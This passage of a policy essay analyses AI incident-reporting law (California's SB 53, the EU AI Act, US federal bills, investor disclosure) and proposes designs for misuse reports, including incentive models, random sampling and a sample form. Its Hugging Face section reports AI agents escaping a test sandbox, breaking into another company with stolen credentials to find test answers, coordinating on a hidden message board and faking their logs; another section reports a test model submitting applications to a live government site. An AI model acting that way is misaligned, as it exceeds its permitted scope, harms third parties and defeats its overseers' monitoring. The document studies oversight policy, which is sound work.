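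A serious incident directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for failing to meet the Act's reporting duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million, much more than the $1 million in California.

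This definition could cover more misuse because it has no minimum of 50 casualties and counts indirect harm, which may include harm that a user causes with a model's help. The theft of airline passengers' records is the most likely of the three cases to qualify, since EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. GTG-1002 might qualify if one of the break-ins seriously damaged a company or disrupted infrastructure. The Burke Institute's posts probably wouldn't, because few people saw them. The provider would also have to know enough about the victims to judge how serious the harm was.

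### The Hugging Face breach

A control incident in July 2026 showed how high the American reporting threshold is. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, then moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials.

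OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. No outsider directed them, so this wasn't misuse. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

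Arnold and Llerena had worked through that category in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the financial harm was limited.

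METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the missing evidence in late August, after Snow had testified. It had investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving a developer than breaking out of a sandbox does. Given that evidence, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends mainly on how much the breach indicates about the risk of future catastrophes, and OpenAI makes the first judgement on that.

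Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a report only after the developer has established that an incident was dangerous, when the report is supposed to give officials the information they need to judge how dangerous it was. A company that investigates less thoroughly is also less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to report.

The public still learned more about the breach than an SB 53 report would have had to contain. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Those are the facts a regulator would most want when judging whether OpenAI had been careless.

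OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable under the European law but that future incidents may not be. The European definition also depends on harm, so a similar escape that OpenAI stopped before it reached another company might not qualify.

Thresholds based on harm exclude misuse for the same reason. An early case that does little damage is the least likely to be reportable, even though it can show what a worse one would look like and gives officials the most time to act.

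California began to reconsider its rules after the breach. The attorney general announced an investigation. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Ziosi and colleagues still thought California needed to make sure developers reported enough about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, 2026).

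Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OES's first annual summary may not make this clear, because a summary with no incidents could just mean that every developer decided its own cases didn't have to be reported.

### The federal position

As of December 2026, no U.S. federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents. The most detailed proposal for such a duty is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 25 June. The bill would require developers of models that the Commerce Department considers risky to notify the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The department could fine them up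 to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation.

Moran's bill covers incidents even if they caused no harm. These include models trying to evade human oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and the discovery of capabilities that could seriously help people attack important software or develop weapons. The bill also covers near-misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, such as a would-be attacker losing interest. GTG-1002 would probably qualify as evidence of what Claude could do for hackers, and the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify too. The Burke Institute campaign wouldn't, because the bill doesn't cover propaganda unless the department adds it later.

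In return for this openness, Congress would limit how officials could use the reports. No government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still use the reports to prevent a danger, and could act against the developer on evidence they had obtained independently. Developers would have less reason to hide a failed safeguard, but a regulator that learned about the failure only from the report might struggle to base a new rule on it.

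By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three broader bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, had been proposed by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER used four triggers for a critical safety incident, much as California does, but three of them required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. For example, a developer would have had to report unauthorised access to its model weights even if nobody was injured.

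The White House has moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the disclosure process. Congress had passed no law requiring this, but Hashim and colleagues write that the administration already in effect requires approval before a company can release an advanced model, so developers have a strong reason to comply. The task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

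The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies (NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence; and CISA, which protects civilian networks) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They asked developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the cause, and share control incidents and near-misses with the government. Hoefer notes that the practices exclude cases in which an outside adversary directed the model. They therefore don't cover most of the cases in threat reports, although the task force's process is meant to include hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

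### Duties to investors

Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Unlike a report to OES, this disclosure is public. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company already had the same duty.

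The rule covers attacks on a company's own information systems. If someone stole Claude's weights from Anthropic, the company might have to tell investors within days. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. If someone instead used Claude to steal from an airline, the airline might have to disclose the attack, but Anthropic normally wouldn't.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Paying $10 million in compensation for a misuse case would take 10% of a developer's annual revenue if it earned $100 million, but only 0.05% if it earned $20 billion. A large developer could treat nearly every misuse case as immaterial unless it threatened the company's reputation or led to new regulation. Companies that judge materiality for themselves can use it to justify not reporting incidents, as Amir and colleagues found with cyberattacks.

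Listing may affect threat reports more through the general ban on misleading investors. Before its listing, Anthropic claimed that an attacker had never compromised its systems. If a listed company made a claim like this and its share price fell when the claim turned out to be false, investors could sue. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against any company, listed or not, that deceives consumers about its safeguards. A lawyer reviewing Anthropic's next threat report has good reason to cut any claim the company can't document, and may also advise leaving out an embarrassing case that no law requires the company to publish.

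## How to design mandatory reports that inform

A lawyer who advises a developer to leave an embarrassing case out of its threat report will change that advice only if hiding the case becomes riskier than reporting it. Lawmakers therefore have to set the consequences for withholding cases before they decide what the reports must include.

### When a company will report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the basic condition for self-reporting. A company that has broken a rule will report itself only if doing so costs it no more than the fine for staying silent and being caught, multiplied by the probability of being caught. If the fine is $1 million and the probability is 20%, the company will report only if doing so costs it $200,000 or less.

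Lawsuits and lost customers can make reporting very expensive. If they would cost a developer $2 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to make it report, even if it is certain to get caught.

That calculation slightly understates the incentive to report, because a company caught hiding a case usually faces the lawsuits as well as the fine. By staying silent, it risks losing $3 million, not just the $1 million fine, so it will report if its chance of getting caught is at least two-thirds. A larger fine lowers that threshold.

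| Fine for hiding a case | Chance of getting caught that makes reporting the cheaper choice |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 67% |
| $3 million | 40% |
| $18 million | 10% |
| $600 million | 0.3% |

No state is likely to discover two-thirds of the misuse that developers don't report, because most of the evidence is in the developers' own records. California would need a larger fine, a better way of finding unreported cases, or both.

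It could also make reporting cheaper. Suppose the fine for hiding a violation is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, so a violator who stays silent expects to lose $2 million. Kaplow and Shavell showed that a violator will confess if the authorities charge slightly less than $2 million for doing so. Companies that confess still pay about $2 million, so they have about as much reason as before to avoid violations. The authorities save money because they needn't investigate companies that have confessed. If 30 out of 100 companies confess and the authorities investigate a fifth of the rest, they investigate 14 companies instead of 20.

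Lawsuits offset some of this discount. If a confession also brings $2 million in legal costs, the authorities would have to waive the whole fine to persuade the company to confess. If it brings more, even a full waiver won't be enough.

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers such a discount under its Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and disclose their violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to this had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the study found no evidence of either among facilities with worse records. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) concluded that the companies that came forward had earned their lighter treatment.

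Companies chose whether to take part, so some may have been improving anyway. They were also more likely to use the policy for breaches of reporting rules than for serious emissions. A discount might therefore lead AI developers to report many late forms but few broken safeguards. Regulators also don't yet have long compliance records to help them decide which developers deserve fewer inspections.

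Developers could also put down money in advance. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments, outside experts and each other. It suggests backing voluntary commitments with a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A compulsory scheme could use the same device, so that a developer would lose money by default if it stopped cooperating.

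### When fines produce too many reports

Kaplow and Shavell found that the fine for hiding a violation should be as large as possible. That advice can backfire when a company reports on its customers instead of on itself. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) studies banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. Banks pay fines for suspicious transactions they miss but nothing for reporting innocent ones, so heavy fines encourage them to report too much.

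A simplified version of his model shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a developer's software flags 1,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. A reviewer reads them all and judges 80% of each group correctly. She therefore finds 260 accounts suspicious, 80 of them dangerous and 180 harmless. If the company reports those 260, 31% of its reports concern real dangers. If it reports all 1,000, only 10% do, and the police can't tell which accounts she found suspicious.

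Now suppose each report costs $1,000 to file, and the state discovers one in ten of the dangerous users whom the company doesn't report. An account that looks suspicious has a 31% chance of being dangerous, so not reporting it carries a 3.1% risk of a fine. For an account that looks harmless, the risk is about 0.27%. The company will report the suspicious accounts if the fine is more than $32,500, and the harmless-looking ones too if it is more than $370,000. A $1 million fine would therefore overwhelm the police with reports.

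Takáts suggested lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report. In the example, a $2,000 fee would raise the cost of a report to $3,000 and the higher threshold to $1.11 million. The company would then report only the 260 suspicious accounts, even with a $1 million fine. But a fee would be hard to defend politically after an attack, when officials would have to explain why the government had charged companies for warnings.

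American banks began filing suspicious activity reports in 1996. Fines grew, reaching $50 million for one bank, and banks filed more reports. Money-laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Takáts (2011) concluded that more reports can mean less information. The pattern fits his model, but prosecutions may also have fallen because prosecutors were busy with other crimes.

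Evidence from Europe is more encouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the additional reports were not all low-quality. Inspectors can see how a bank searches for suspicious transactions, whereas fines apply only to cases that come to light later. In the Netherlands, banks filed fewer but better reports, perhaps because Dutch banks and officials cooperate more than American ones do.

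An AI developer whose reviewers misjudge an ambiguous conversation resembles Takáts' bank. A large fine for that mistake will mostly lead reviewers to report every ambiguous conversation. A developer whose managers know that a safeguard has failed and hide it resembles Kaplow and Shavell's violator. A large fine makes more sense in this case because the managers have a definite fact to confess. A reporting law should set different penalties for misjudgment and concealment.

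American law already requires online companies to report one kind of misuse, apparent child abuse material, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But the law doesn't require companies to search for the material, so a company that barely looks can comply with very few reports. OpenAI publishes an exact count of its reports, but that count doesn't show how much the company missed. Child abuse material is also easier to define than most misuse. A reviewer can usually recognise it on sight, but needs context to tell whether someone asking about a crime is researching a novel or planning to commit the crime.

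A law can avoid much of the volume problem by requiring immediate reports only for the most serious cases. Developers could cover the rest with regular totals and a fixed-size sample of cases, so a larger fine wouldn't lead them to file more reports.

### Near misses and safe harbours

Aviation officials learn a lot from events that hurt nobody. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA. NASA removes the names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

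Several proposals would extend AI reporting to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have done so. It draws lessons from nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It also discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies, and how thresholds for compulsory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also argues for combining different kinds of reporting. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and would make reporting a legal duty.

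For misuse, the definition of a near miss needs to be narrow. If it covered every harmful request that a model refused, developers would have to report an enormous number of clumsy attempts. A more useful definition would cover cases where a safeguard against severe harm failed but no harm followed, such as when a model gave someone useful help with a pathogen before staff closed the account.

Aviation's confidentiality is also hard to copy. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers might be able to identify the developer in an unusual case even with its name removed. Pilots also write about their own mistakes, whereas a developer's report may pass through several lawyers. Individual employees might be more candid, so an agency without enforcement powers could take confidential reports from them as well as official ones from their employers. California's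 law already protects whistleblowers, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting by limiting how others can use a report against the company that filed it. In the earlier example, a report cost the company $2 million in lawsuits and getting caught hiding a case cost it $3 million, so it took a 67% chance of getting caught to make the company report. If a safe harbour cut the cost of a report to $200,000 and left the $3 million loss unchanged, a 7% chance would be enough.

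But the $1.8 million the company saves may be money its victims would have won. The families in Tumbler Ridge are suing over what OpenAI's staff knew, and a broad safe harbour could have blocked their best evidence. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by protecting the report but not the underlying messages, logs and emails, which plaintiffs could still demand in court.

That doesn't help people who never learn they have a claim. A company could report a data theft confidentially without telling the people whose records were stolen. A safe harbour should therefore apply only if the developer has warned the victims it can identify, unless the police ask it to wait. It also shouldn't protect false reports. The public would still need regular figures, because a regulator that keeps every report secret is hard to hold to account.

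Developers may have other reasons to contribute reports. Kolt and colleagues proposed that only companies that contribute should receive the reports of others. This is a good incentive for a company that wants to learn about attackers. But it would leave the least cooperative developers without warnings that could protect their users, so urgent warnings should go to everyone.

### Figures that officials can compare

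To put a developer's cases in proportion, a regulator needs to know how many accounts were in use, how many the software flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many the company banned for each kind of misuse. Companies would also have to count these in the same way.

Existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents don't share a common format. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems through which people can report to AI developers, security organisations and public databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Their categories often didn't match, so someone who found the same flaw in two companies' models might have to describe it in two ways.

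Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what to do first. Developers, for example, needed to know which version of the model was involved, where the user was, and whether the user had reached the model through a website, their own software or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

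The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, starts with a few questions, and the answers determine which others appear. Only six of its 17 to 30 fields are required. People can send the finished report to several organisations at once in a machine-readable format.

FLARE-AI is for volunteers, who may give up if a form is too long. A large developer with a legal duty to report has less excuse for giving up, but it would benefit from the same approach. It could skip the questions about laboratory equipment when reporting a romance scam, and send one submission to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

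Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems included guidance on child abuse material, which is illegal to possess or send. A mandatory form should include instructions for companies to report such material through the existing clearinghouse and never attach it to the form.

Europe's experience with platforms' moderation reports suggests that officials should specify how to calculate each figure as well as what to call it. They should also change any standard tests from time to time, since cigarette makers learned to score well on a test that never changed.

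A law that applies only to the companies that train models will miss some misuse. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that developers can't easily observe incidents involving models whose weights they have released. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals built such a worm, the models' developers would have no account records to report.

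Matias and Zhang want the duty to report to extend to other companies that help deploy models. A cloud company that hosts an open model may notice an attack, though it may know less about the model than the developer does. They also warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

### A random sample of cases

Totals show how much misuse a developer caught but reveal little about what it involved. To learn more, the regulator could examine cases chosen at random. The developer would send a numbered list of every account it had banned for misuse, and the regulator would then draw 100 numbers. Because the developer would submit the list first, it couldn't replace an awkward case with a different one.

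The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed show how much this could reveal. Suppose half of them had used Claude to write malware, and officials drew 100 at random. The margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) × √(732 ÷ 831) ≈ 0.092

About 19 times in 20, the sample would therefore give a figure between 41% and 59%. The margin of error is widest when the true proportion is half, so 100 cases would be enough to estimate any proportion to within about nine percentage points. A sample of 100 from 8,000 accounts would have a margin of just under ten points, so large developers wouldn't need to describe many more cases than small ones.

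A random sample is bad at finding rare cases. If eight of the 832 accounts had involved biological weapons, a random sample of 100 would have had a 36% chance of including none of them. Developers should therefore report every case in the most serious categories and sample the rest.

If a reviewer needs four hours to write up a sampled case and remove personal details, a sample of 100 cases would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. That is a small expense for OpenAI but could be a large one for a start-up, which could report fewer cases and accept a wider margin of error.

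To learn what misuse a developer missed, reviewers would have to check accounts it hadn't banned, not just a sample of those it had. Suppose a developer has banned 8,000 accounts for misuse and has 10 million that it hasn't banned. Reviewers check 10,000 of the unbanned accounts at random and find five that are being used for misuse. At that rate, the developer missed about 5,000 accounts, so it caught 8,000 out of 13,000, or about 62%.

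Five is a small number, so this estimate is rough. Allowing for chance, the company may have missed anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,700 accounts, which puts its detection rate between 41% and 83%. Reviewers would also overlook some clever attackers. Even so, officials would learn much more from this figure than from a count of bans, and repeating the exercise would improve the estimate.

This kind of sample also removes much of a company's incentive to avoid looking for misuse. Without it, a company with no investigators could comply with a reporting law by having nothing to report. If the company had to check random accounts, the misuse it had ignored would show up as a low detection rate.

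The main objection is privacy. Nearly all of the 10,000 users would be innocent, and people discuss their illnesses and marriages with chatbots. Developers could limit the intrusion by having software summarise the conversations first, as Anthropic already does, and by sending the regulator only the counts. Checking fewer accounts would protect more people but reveal less. At the same rate of misuse, a sample of 1,000 would have a 61% chance of including no misuse at all. Lawmakers could reasonably decide that this much reading is justified only for the largest developers' services.

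Detailed figures could also help attackers. A fraudster learns little from hearing that one developer catches 62% of misuse, but he could use a table comparing companies to pick the one with the lowest detection rate. The regulator could get the rates immediately and publish them later, after the companies have had time to improve.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard template for reports on models that companies use in-house, so that outsiders can compare developers. It would put the safeguards against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them could show such employees how to get around them. A misuse report could likewise have public and confidential parts, provided that the company had to justify each item it wanted to keep secret.

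### Checking what companies file

A developer could still leave cases off the numbered list. To test for this, an auditor could pick 50 misuse bans at random from the raw records of closed accounts and look for each one on the list. If the developer had left off 10% of its cases, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had left off 1%, the chance would be only about 39%, so an auditor who suspected the developer of omitting a few awkward cases would need a larger sample or a tip.

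The test fails if the company has also deleted the records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, therefore recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve. This conflicts with privacy, because hackers and litigants could also obtain the conversations a company keeps for an auditor. A compromise would be to keep full records of banned accounts for a few years and only basic data about everyone else.

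Penalties for leaving something out are easier to justify when reporting is mandatory. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, such penalties made some companies stop publishing altogether, but a company that has to file every six months doesn't have that option. The penalty should depend on what the company knew, or careful companies would be penalized for honest mistakes that careless ones never notice.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI systems, using criteria due by 1 May 2027. According to Moses, an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone sues. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and reporting.

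Auditors may find it difficult to be independent of developers, because both hire from the same small group of experts. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to California's law lists about 20 writers and advisers. Since working on the guide, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports. This doesn't mean their advice was biased, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards for documenting and minimising such conflicts of interest.

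### What reformers proposed in 2026

Of the seven recommendations made by GovAI, a research organisation, the two that matter most for misuse are to include near misses in mandatory reports and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. GovAI also wants governments to try out safe harbours, and developers to plan how they will fix a failure, show that they have done so and share the lessons with the industry. The others cover preserving data, incidents during training, testing and internal use, and more reliable ways of tracing what an AI agent did.

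GovAI was responding mainly to control incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Independent investigations would be just as useful in misuse cases, since outsiders could ask why reviewers had dismissed a warning. But all seven recommendations start from an individual incident, so even if governments adopted them, officials wouldn't know how much misuse there was unless they also asked for totals and random samples.

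In the Carnegie Endowment's guide, Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks that evidence. They argue that early decisions, including how officials sort information about incidents, will shape for years how the state manages risks. A small office that receives 100 sampled cases from each developer has to know which to read first. It could start with cases in which a safeguard failed, then look for the same failure at other companies.

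California's government went further a week later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and broader incident reporting. The state would also gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency.

The shutdown power could discourage the reports that officials would need to use it well. Suppose a developer thinks reporting a serious case carries a 1% chance of a shutdown that would cost it $500 million. That adds $5 million to the expected cost of the report, five times California's current maximum fine. A state that wants both the power and the reports should shorten shutdowns for developers that report early and set a much larger penalty for hiding an emergency.

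### A sample form for misuse

A large developer could file a form like this every six months. All the entries are invented. It starts with totals.

| What the developer reports | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in use | 10 million | Everyone |
| Accounts that software flagged | 40,000 | Everyone |
| Flagged accounts that a person reviewed | 36,000 | Everyone |
| Bans for misuse, by type | 8,000: fraud 4,600, hacking 1,500, influence operations 700, threats of violence 280, weapons 20, other 900 | Everyone |
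| Referrals to the police over threats of violence | 60 | Everyone |
| Random check of accounts not banned | 10,000 checked, 5 misusing the model | The regulator now, everyone after a year |
| Changes in detection since the last report | New fraud classifier from March | The regulator |
| Cases missing from the numbered list, with reasons | 3, at the request of the police | The regulator |

The developer would then fill in a page for each of the 100 random cases and for every case in the most serious categories.

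| Question about the case | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it in the report? | Drawn at random | Everyone |
| What kind of misuse was it? | Fraud: a romance scam | Everyone |
| Which model did the user have, and how did they reach it? | The standard chatbot, through the website | Everyone |
| When did the misuse start, when did the company notice and when did it act? | 3 February, 20 February, 21 February | The regulator; everyone sees the month |
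| Where did the lead come from? | The company's own software | Everyone |
| What did the model do, and what did that add? | Translated messages; probably saved time, but nobody has measured it | Everyone |
| What harm does the company know about? | Three victims lost $40,000, according to a police complaint | Everyone |
| Which safeguard failed? | The fraud filter missed the first 17 days | The regulator |
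| Who was responsible, and how sure is the company? | Unknown | Everyone |
| Whom did the company warn, and when? | Two dating sites, on 25 February | Everyone |
| What technical traces could help others? | Two domain names and six phone numbers | Security teams and the regulator |

The form should accept "unknown" as an answer, because a developer that has to fill in every box will guess. If one developer answers "unknown" far more often than its competitors, an inspector can ask how thoroughly it investigated.

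The developer would report cases that threaten lives to the police or another suitable authority straight away, without waiting for the six-monthly form. The totals in the form would still help officials check how the developer decides which cases to report. In the example, the developer banned 280 accounts for threats of violence and referred 60 of them to the police, so an official could ask to see a random sample of the other 220.
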